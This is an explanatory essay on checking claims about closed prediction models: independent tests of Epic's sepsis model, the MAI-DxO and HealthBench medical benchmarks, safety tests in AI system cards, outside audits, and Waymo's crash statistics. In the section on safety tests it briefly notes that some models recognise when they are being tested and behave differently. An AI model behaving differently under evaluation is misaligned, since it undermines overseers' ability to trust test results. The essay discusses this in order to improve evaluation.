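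A careful forger could still pass every check in the table. Software can generate records with realistic gaps, no duplicates and plausible links between age, glucose and stroke. A forger could also take a real hospital's records and change only the outcomes, so that nearly every column would look right. The forger could then add a false account of where the data came from, including a hospital's name and an ethics approval number. To catch this, a journal would have to contact the hospital, using an address that the authors did not supply, and ask it to compare a random sample of rows with its records.

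## The Epic sepsis model: a hospital product tested by outsiders

A hospital that runs a prediction model on its own patients can test the model even if the maker keeps the code private, because the hospital knows where its records came from and usually learns what happened to each patient. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this with the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals were already using, and found it much less accurate than its maker had reported.

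Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis, so hospitals want software that warns doctors early.

### What the model did and what Epic disclosed

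Epic Systems makes the electronic health record software that more than half of US hospitals use, and it added the sepsis model to that software in 2018. The model is a logistic regression that Epic trained on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The records came from three healthcare organisations that Epic did not name, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

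Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model turns the data in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches a cut-off the hospital chose, the software alerts staff. By 2021, 170 Epic customers were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

Those customers could learn much more about the model than the public could. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that a customer website had accuracy figures and information about how the model was trained. But nobody had published an independent test, so hospitals had to rely mainly on Epic's own figures.

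### The Michigan test

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published the first independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The test covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the hospital had recorded a diagnosis code for sepsis and the patient had shown two signs of widespread inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays.

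The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With so many cases, the 95% confidence interval was only 0.62 to 0.64, so chance does not explain the gap.

The hospital's cut-off was a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. The published totals are enough to work out what happened at that cut-off:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
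| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was 843 out of 2,552, or 33%. The positive predictive value follows from the sensitivity, the share of stays with sepsis (6.6%) and the share with an alert (18.1%):

$$\frac{0.33 \times 0.066}{0.181} \approx 0.12$$

About one alert in eight was correct, so staff would have to examine eight patients to find one case of sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert in each stay.

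When the model gave no alert, the patient was free of sepsis 95% of the time, compared with 93% for all patients. The chance of sepsis was 6.6% overall, 12.1% with an alert and 5.4% without one, so neither an alert nor its absence was very informative to a doctor.

Many of the 843 detections were also of little use because doctors had already given antibiotics in time. The model identified only 183 patients who had not received them promptly, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

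### Epic's reply

Epic said the Michigan team had chosen a low cut-off, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one, with fewer false alarms. The company also said that hospitals have to tune the model before using it, and that in real use it would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

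The point about the 183 patients is fair, since finding even a few missed cases may be worth many false alarms. The complaint about the cut-off is much weaker. A higher cut-off would have reduced the false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of the cases and would then have missed more. The cut-off also can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on it. Tuning doesn't seem to explain it either, because this version of the model had fixed coefficients and a hospital could change little besides the cut-off.

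Epic also cited research on 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. This association does not establish that the alerts prevented any deaths. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model.

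### Why the two sets of figures differed

Singh said that Epic had defined sepsis differently but was not wrong in its analysis. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which are unreliable for this purpose because hospitals and departments bill differently. It also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In Singh's view, the model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise as sepsis and when they would do so.

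Kamran and colleagues, another Michigan group that included Singh, measured how much the timing of the scores mattered. They used 77,582 stays between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis, and kept the cut-off of 6. They looked for four orders that suggest a doctor already suspects sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. In 85% of the sepsis stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

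| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the first row looks excellent, but it includes alerts about patients who already had sepsis. In the last row, a patient with an alert had a 5% chance of sepsis, the same as any patient. The model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. This is the same kind of leakage as predicting high blood pressure from blood-pressure drugs.

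The fall is also partly due to having less information early in a stay. To measure this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they excluded later scores. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that the model depended partly on what doctors had already done. Epic responded that other organisations had studied the model in different workflows and found benefits for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

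A model's measured performance can also depend on whether researchers give each hospital stay one score, usually its highest, or judge every score separately by whether sepsis followed within a few hours. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to a newer version of Epic's model at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 with one score per stay and 0.62 with every score judged separately.

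The first method gave a higher score partly because patients without sepsis typically left within five hours, so they had few chances to set off a false alarm. In patients who developed sepsis, the method also ignored false alarms more than eight hours before onset. The second method is closer to the experience of staff, who receive alerts one at a time, but its result depends on how many hours ahead the researchers look.

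Without the data behind Epic's own evaluation, outsiders can't work out how much each of these differences contributed to the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.

### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released version 2, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time outsiders found similar figures:

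| Study | Patients | Training | AUROC, one score per stay | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 visits at four health systems | Adjusted locally | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 visits at nine hospitals | Trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 stays at three hospitals | Epic's general version | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

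The first study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), found that version 2 was better than version 1 at every site. Wong and Singh had also worked on the 2021 study. Version 2's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when only scores from before a doctor's first sepsis-related order were counted, so the worst fault of version 1 seems to be largely fixed. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.84 at one of the four systems and 0.65 at another, so the poor result from Michigan did not apply everywhere.

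The model's measured performance still depends on how sepsis is defined. The second study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), tested one set of scores at the Mass General Brigham hospitals against three definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 under a CDC definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.94 under the definition used in US hospital quality reports. Researchers commonly use Sepsis-3, and the hospitals had trained the model on it.

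The mix of patients affects the AUROC even more. About two-thirds of the visits in that study were by people who went home from the emergency department, few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The lower figure is probably more relevant to a doctor on a ward.

Version 2's scores are also unreliable in the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If all of these cases count as missed, the sensitivity there falls from 60% to 42%.

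Even a correct alert may come too late to help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians, who read accounts of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At two of the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the typical correct alert came less than five hours before that point. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner in a written case than on a busy ward, so the problem may be smaller than the survey suggests.

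False alarms remain common. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeated alerts for a set period after the first, such as eight hours. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can silence a later, correct one. None of these studies measured whether the alerts save lives, which would take a trial.

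Hospitals have been slow to stop using version 1, despite better evidence. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2.

### Why outsiders could test it without the code

The Michigan researchers needed only each patient's scores, the time of each score, and a record of who developed sepsis and when. Epic's software stored the scores in the hospital's records, alongside diagnoses, laboratory results and drug orders. The test did not use the model's formula, so it would have worked just as well if Epic had kept the formula secret.

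Researchers could have seen that the model's accuracy was lower before treatment without knowing its inputs, but knowing that antibiotics were among them helped explain why. Even with the scores, they could not reproduce Epic's 0.76 to 0.83, because they did not have Epic's patients.

Only customers get this kind of access, so a university without an Epic hospital could not have run the test. A hospital considering the product can't test it until it gets the scores for its own patients. Before deciding whether to use version 2, Mass General Brigham sensibly ran it for more than five months, storing the scores without showing them to doctors. Hiding the scores also prevents the alerts from changing doctors' behaviour, and so the results, during the test.

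### Testing in each hospital

The results for Epic's model support Van Calster and colleagues' argument that one good external validation is not enough. In Wong and colleagues' study, the cut-off that detected 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed many more patients. Version 1 also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

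For the same reason, hospitals need to repeat the test periodically. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), an editorial published with the 2021 study, argued that health systems should employ data scientists to evaluate such models, just as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients.

A large university hospital can do that, but a small one may have nobody who can extract the scores and write a workable definition of sepsis. It also has too few cases to measure the model's accuracy precisely. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 cases of sepsis between them in five and a half months. If a hospital with about 51 cases measured a sensitivity of 60%, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 13 percentage points. Retraining would be harder still, because Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 visits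 to train its version, and those two hospitals together would need about ten years to reach that number.

Small hospitals could share the work of testing the model. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study each ran the same analysis on their own records and combined only the results, so no patient data left any site. A group of rural hospitals could do the same with a script from a university or Epic. A hospital on its own could at least have a doctor review 100 alerts, which would usually be enough to distinguish a positive predictive value of 12% from one of 25% but would not reveal the cases the model missed.

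### The US disclosure rules

A hospital that can't run its own test has to rely on what the maker discloses. In December 2023 the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised the HTI-1 rule. It applied to federally certified health-record software, which hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. The rule was separate from the approval of AI tools as medical devices.

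Since January 2025, makers of such software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The list, often called a "model card", includes who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the maker will maintain it. Makers also had to manage the tool's risks.

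HTI-1 did not require makers to publish code or have anyone else test the tool. Healthcare Dive reported that the information went to a limited set of users, not to the public. The rule would probably have done little to prevent the problems with version 1, since Epic said in 2021 that its customers could already see the formula, the inputs and the accuracy figures. A careful reader could still have noticed the problems with the billing codes and the antibiotics from a model card, and a hospital can compare the card's figure with its own.

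In December 2025 ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would withdraw the model-card requirements. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The first reason has some merit, since model cards don't help patients if nobody reads them, but the requirements had been in force for less than a year, which left little time to demonstrate a benefit.

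ONC finalised HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. The rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 ONC had proposed, but it still eliminates the model cards, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was published on 28 October and takes effect on 27 December, apart from some provisions that start on 1 January 2027. After that, hospitals that want the information in the model cards will have to negotiate for it in their contracts, and the small hospitals that can't test a model themselves will probably have the least bargaining power.

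## Closed language models: diagnostic scores and safety tests that outsiders cannot rerun

Hospitals could test Epic's sepsis model without its code because they ran it on their own patients and the software stored every score. Some newer medical systems instead send text to a large language model that runs on its developer's computers. Outsiders never receive the weights, and the developer can change or withdraw the model at any time.

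A study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 tested Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on simulated cases. The system found the right diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

### How MAI-DxO questions a simulated patient

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the method in an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. To build the test, called SDBench, they turned each of 304 difficult teaching cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* since 2017 into a text exchange. The doctor or program starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests by name, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

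A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case report and releases only what the player asks for. A player who orders a chest scan gets the findings but no interpretation. The published cases don't include every test a doctor might want. At first the gatekeeper replied that the missing results were not available, but players could infer from this that they were on the wrong track, so it now invents a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

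Another language model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, which roughly means the patient's treatment would have been right.

MAI-DxO is a program that directs an existing language model. It has the model play five doctors, who rank the most likely diseases, choose tests, challenge the leading diagnosis, look for cheaper options and check for mistakes. In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, used alone, investigated antibiotic poisoning and reached the wrong diagnosis at a simulated cost of $3,431. Under MAI-DxO, the same model asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

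The panel of doctors usually makes much less difference to accuracy. Antipov (2026), in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, reports that in the *Science* study OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the journal cases on its own and 83.2% under MAI-DxO. So GPT-5 alone accounts for about 43 of the 47 percentage points by which the system beat the physicians.

The panel seems more useful for controlling costs. With a tight budget, MAI-DxO spent $1,303 per case and was right 79.6% of the time, while the physicians spent $4,725. Without a budget, it spent $5,431, more than the physicians.

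### What simulated cases leave untested

Every patient in the journal cases has a disease, so the 83% is a kind of sensitivity with no corresponding specificity. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives. A program that diagnosed a serious illness in everyone would not lose marks for it on this test. In a clinic, where most people with a headache don't have a brain tumour, the same program would send many healthy people for scans and biopsies.

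The system also gets tidier information than a doctor does. The gatekeeper answers in clinical language and already has the findings of the physical examination, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. Somebody also has to examine the patient and read the scan, and Antipov notes that MAI-DxO did neither.

The comparison with physicians is also less impressive than it looks. The physicians were generalists, hospital doctors and emergency doctors working alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. In the 2025 version, 21 physicians scored 20%, but they were not allowed to use search engines, in case they found the published answers. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and had no patient at risk. In the *Science* study, physicians without reference materials scored 22% and those with them scored 36%. The gap between 83% and 36% is still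 large, and it probably reflects a real advantage on written puzzles.

The study measured neither treatment nor patients' health. Microsoft's next study will involve real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Antipov reports that the patients will receive their usual care and also use MAI-DxO, and that specialists will compare its conclusions with those doctors reach independently. That would test the system on ordinary symptoms and real answers, but not whether it improves health.

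All 15 authors of the *Science* study work for Microsoft and own its shares, and nobody outside the company has yet repeated the result.

### What Microsoft released

Microsoft released much more than Google did with its breast-screening study in 2020. The project's website, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, in *SDBench*, offers the test itself but not the system that achieved the headline score:

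| Part of the study | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|
| Journal cases | The full set, with a licence from the journal |
| Cases from hospital records | The full set, after training and approval from PhysioNet, the site that distributes the MIMIC database |
| Artificial cases | Five, free to anyone, for trying out the software |
| Gatekeeper and judge | Code and prompts (the instructions given to the language model) |
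| Simple agent for testing a model alone | Code and prompt |
| MAI-DxO | A description of how it works, but no code on the website |
| GPT-5 | Paid use through an online service, without the weights |
| Transcripts and individual diagnoses | None on the website |

A university that buys the licence can therefore test GPT-5 on the journal cases and see whether it scores about 79%. This check is useful because GPT-5 alone produced most of the advantage over physicians. But the university can't rerun the test that produced the 83% score without MAI-DxO's code. It would have to write its own instructions for the five simulated doctors, and a different score might only reflect differences in those instructions.

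Cost is not much of an obstacle. Nori and colleagues put the price of running the language model at about 15 cents per case in 2025, so all 304 cases would have cost around $46. A university could easily afford to run a newer model at ten times that price.

Publishing the individual diagnoses would help too. On 304 cases, the difference between 78.9% and 83.2% is 13 cases. Whether that could be luck depends on how many cases MAI-DxO solved that GPT-5 alone missed, and how many GPT-5 alone solved that MAI-DxO missed. If those numbers were 13 and 0, the panel would almost certainly have helped, but if they were 40 and 27, chance could easily explain the difference. In the 2025 version, the panel improved accuracy significantly for most models but not for o3, which was already strong.

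### Why a rerun may give a different score

Even with all of the code, an outsider might not get the same score, for four reasons.

**The model may have changed or been withdrawn.** In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. If a paper names only "GPT-4", a checker can't tell which version to use. Recording the exact version solves this until the developer retires it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for programmers in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it, and nobody outside the company can now rerun a study that depended on it. The 83% result will also become impossible to reproduce when OpenAI withdraws GPT-5, the default model in Microsoft's test software.

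Models with public weights don't have this problem, because anyone can keep a copy. Microsoft also tested MAI-DxO with models from Meta and DeepSeek, according to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). The Meta and DeepSeek models in the 2025 version have public weights. Medical studies should include at least one such model. Its scores may be lower, but people will still be able to check them in ten years.

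**Answers vary between runs.** A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and fixing a random seed doesn't help much when the model runs on somebody else's computers. GitKraken, a software company whose coding test uses models through the same online service as Microsoft's, warns in its *Benchmark Design* that such results are not fully reproducible. The service may send the same request to different computers, and the judge's decisions can vary too.

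A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a system always solves 73% of the 304 cases, never solves 7%, and has an even chance on the other 20%, or about 61 cases. Its average score is 83%. The standard deviation of the number it solves in one run is

$$\sqrt{61 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 3.9$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. Two runs of the same system could then differ by about 3.6 points through luck alone, which is almost as large as the panel's 4.3-point gain. The real share of uncertain cases may be smaller or larger. A checker should run the whole test several times and compare the averages.

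**A language model grades the answers.** Replacing this judge may change every score. In 2025, Microsoft used o3 as the judge, and MAI-DxO also used o3 for its best results, so the model was grading its own answers. Nori and colleagues had physicians regrade 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from people. The physicians disagreed with the judge on five and thought it had been too strict on four of those. An error rate of about 4% can't explain a 47-point gap, though it could matter for a four-point gap.

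**The models' training data may have included the cases and their answers**, even though the journal keeps them behind a paywall. To check, Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The models did at least as well on these as on the 248 older ones, which suggests that memorising didn't help much. But with so few new cases, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points either way, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

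This check also stops working for newer models, because all 304 cases were public by 2025 and a model trained in 2026 may have seen every one. A simple test would be to ask for a diagnosis from only the opening two or three sentences of each case, which MAI-DxO already has a setting for. If a new model did much better on the older cases than on ones published after its training, it would probably have memorised some of the older ones.

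### HealthBench: a test anyone can run

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a more open medical test, made up of 5,000 conversations about health, most of them artificial. A language model writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it against criteria specific to that conversation. A group of 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries between them, wrote the more than 48,000 criteria. OpenAI published the conversations, the criteria and the grading code.

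Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. The score for a reply is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned. Take an invented conversation about chest pain with three criteria: telling the person to call an ambulance (10 points), asking about shortness of breath (5 points), and recommending a dangerous drug (−8 points). A reply that mentions the ambulance and also recommends the drug scores

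$$\frac{10 - 8}{10 + 5} \approx 0.13$$

A reader who thinks eight points is too small a penalty can change it and recalculate every model's score, which would be impossible if OpenAI had published only the totals. Outsiders can also test models that OpenAI left out, look at emergencies separately, or replace the grader. Being able to replace the grader matters because the standard one is OpenAI's own GPT-4.1, and OpenAI uses the test to compare its models with its competitors'. Arora and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

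OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 60% for o3 and 32% for an earlier model, GPT-4o. Checking these figures requires access to the same versions of the models, which HealthBench cannot keep available. A good reply to an artificial conversation also does not show that a patient would follow the advice or benefit from it.

### Public tests and secret tests

Publishing a test in full also makes its scores easier to inflate, even by accident. Developers train language models on large amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and scoring criteria. They can also keep adjusting a model until its score on a particular test improves. After a few years, a high score may be a poor measure of how the model handles new questions.

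A secret test avoids most of this, but outsiders can't find its mistakes. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model will score 90%, and readers won't know why. They also can't tell whether the questions resemble what happens in a clinic.

Test makers can get some of both benefits by publishing a sample and keeping the rest secret, or by publishing all the questions once they stop using them. They can also keep adding new cases, as the CASP contest for protein structures does. The *New England Journal of Medicine* could do the same, since it published the 304 cases over about eight and a half years, roughly 36 a year. If it ran MAI-DxO and its competitors on each case shortly before publication, no model could have memorised the answer.

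With a year of such cases, a score of 83% would have a margin of error of about 12 points. That would be precise enough to confirm that MAI-DxO scores far above 36%, but not nearly precise enough to confirm that the panel adds four points.

An independent organisation that held a secret test could also stop developers from running it 20 times and reporting the best result, and could let a few outside experts inspect the questions and report on their quality. But it would have to be independent in practice. In January 2025, after OpenAI had announced a record score on the difficult mathematics test FrontierMath, the research group behind the test, Epoch AI, disclosed that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch had kept some problems from OpenAI to check such results, but many mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement.

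An outsider who tests a closed model has to send the questions to the developer's computers, so a secret test can stop being secret the first time anyone uses it. A contract that forbids the developer to keep or read the questions reduces this risk, but the test's owner has to trust the developer to honour it.

### Safety tests in developers' reports

Openness and secrecy conflict more sharply in tests of whether a model is dangerous. When AI companies release a major new model, they usually publish a report, often called a system card, with safety test results. These tests typically check whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives its users or disobeys instructions.

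These reports generally name or describe each test, give the model's score, compare it with earlier models and sometimes with human experts, and state whether the company thinks the model is safe to release. They often leave out most of the questions, the full transcripts and how the testers got the best performance from the model. So readers can usually see a conclusion and some of the evidence for it, but can't repeat the test.

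Companies have good reasons to withhold some details of their safety tests. A set of questions about making a pathogen, with correct answers, could serve as a manual. Even the questions alone may reveal which steps are hardest. But companies could publish the number of questions, the number of attempts and the margin of error without helping anyone build a weapon.

Reporting standards concentrate on this safer information. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), covers tests for chemical and biological risks. Developers who follow it explain what threat a test is meant to measure, how they built and graded it, which model version they tested and with what tools, how human experts performed, and how the results affected their conclusion. Like TRIPOD+AI, it makes missing information visible, but a completed report can still contain wrong numbers.

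The details of testing matter even more here than in medicine, because the worrying error is a score that is too low rather than too high. Leakage inflates diagnostic scores, which benefits a company selling the tool, whereas careless testing lowers scores for dangerous abilities, which benefits a company that wants to release a language model. A report that a model failed to help with a weapon is therefore reassuring only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed. The model may have refused to answer, lacked a search tool it would have in real use, or had only one attempt where a determined person would make 50. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

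### Outside evaluators and audits

Since companies can't publish everything, some let outside groups test their models privately. These groups include METR, a research organisation in California, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Evaluators may get a model before its release, a version that refuses fewer requests, or confidential information about how the company tested it. They can write their own questions and keep them secret, so the company can't have trained the model on them.

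As with controlled access to medical records, everyone else has to rely on a few approved evaluators. That is much better than relying on the company alone, particularly if the evaluators can publish without its permission. But the company usually decides who gets access, for how long, and what they may see. An evaluator with basic access to the model for a week could easily miss something that a month with full access would reveal. Outside reports should therefore state the terms of access along with the findings.

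An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. It is the first law in any US state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

If the auditors only confirm that a company followed its own written procedures, they could approve a company whose tests were too easy. They could find wrong scores and weak testing by picking a few results, getting the original transcripts and rerunning the tests on the same version of the model, but this would probably require technical staff as well as lawyers and accountants. Annual audits are also too slow to keep up with new releases, so they would be more useful for judging whether a company's testing is reliable than for deciding whether to release a particular model.

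### Verifying results that nobody can rerun

In *Position* (September 2026), the Paris researchers Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet proposed a less demanding check for machine-learning papers in general, accepting that many authors will never release their code. They found public code for only about 40% to 50% of papers at five leading conferences, with a drop in 2025. Salunkhe and colleagues found a rate of 77% for code and data at one of those conferences, and the two counts are hard to reconcile.

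Under one proposal, authors would submit experiment logs and results files with each paper. The logs are automatic records of a model's training and testing, and reviewers would check whether they match the published results. The results files contain the model's individual outputs. Authors would include the code that calculates the scores, and a reviewer would run it. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. The conference would then publish a rating of whether the evidence matched the paper.

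Authors could ask for an exemption, for example if their data are private or a separate organisation holds the test's answers. Copyright would not be an excuse, because reviewers already promise to keep submissions confidential.

Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors can forge results files, and that the checks don't rule out leakage or protect against a program that recognises each test case and looks up the stored answer. The checks would mainly catch honest mistakes and make fraud harder.

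MAI-DxO would be well suited to these checks. It involves no training of its own, so transcripts would take the place of training logs. The transcripts would record every question, reply, test and diagnosis, and the model version and date. The results file for the journal cases would need only 304 rows, each with a diagnosis, the judge's score and the cost. Microsoft has already published the judge's code, so a reviewer could regrade the answers, and a physician could read a sample of them in an afternoon. The journal's copyright would not prevent this under the proposal. Transcripts of the cases from hospital records would be harder to share, but PhysioNet could give them to people it has already approved.

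Passing would show that MAI-DxO's recorded answers add up to 83% and that the judge graded them fairly. It would not show that the result came from a typical run rather than the best of several, or rule out that the model had memorised cases. The transcripts might contain signs of memorisation, such as the model naming a rare disease before it has seen any evidence for it, although that could also be a lucky guess.

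Hicsonmez and colleagues also describe a stronger arrangement, in which authors would upload their code, model and data to a secure server run by an independent organisation. The server would rerun the experiment, and a language model would inspect the code for tricks such as stored answers. They think this is unlikely to happen soon because the server would be expensive and complicated to run.

For MAI-DxO, though, it would take fairly little work. The large language model already runs elsewhere, so Microsoft would need to upload only its own instructions and code, which could stay confidential on the server. An organisation licensed to use the cases could then run the system several times, on old and new cases, for as long as OpenAI keeps GPT-5 available.

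## Waymo's crash figures: published data behind a safety claim

Waymo, a driverless taxi company that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, keeps its driving software private. But it publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, so outsiders can test its claim to be safer than human drivers. They can't rerun the test behind Microsoft's 83% diagnostic score without Microsoft's code. Waymo has less control over the evidence, because its cars crash on public streets and it must report the crashes to the US government.

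### The claim

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
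| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

Waymo's cars had 15 injury collisions with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. For injury crashes involving pedestrians, the figures were 7 and 93. The gap was smallest in rear-end crashes, at 88 against 169. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it has not driven enough miles to show a statistically significant difference.

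### How Waymo calculates the 82%

Waymo says it had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 183 crashes against an expected 1,024. It counts a crash no matter who was at fault or whether the injured person was in its car. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was parked. For example, a crash doesn't count if a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a tree. Waymo's reason is that police records don't list untouched vehicles either.

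The human crash rate takes more work to calculate. Waymo starts from state police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles, and leaves out freeways. It counts vehicles rather than crashes, because two human drivers who collide have each had a crash. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

Two corrections then raise the human crash rate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 accounts for the missing crashes. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

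Waymo also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since taxis tend to work in dense areas with more crashes. In the release notes for its data, Waymo (2025) reports that this adjustment raised the human injury-crash rate from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles when the company introduced it in October 2024. With later data, the rate is 3.77. The rest is simple:

$$\frac{183}{271.3} \approx 0.67 \qquad\qquad 1 - \frac{0.67}{3.77} \approx 0.82$$

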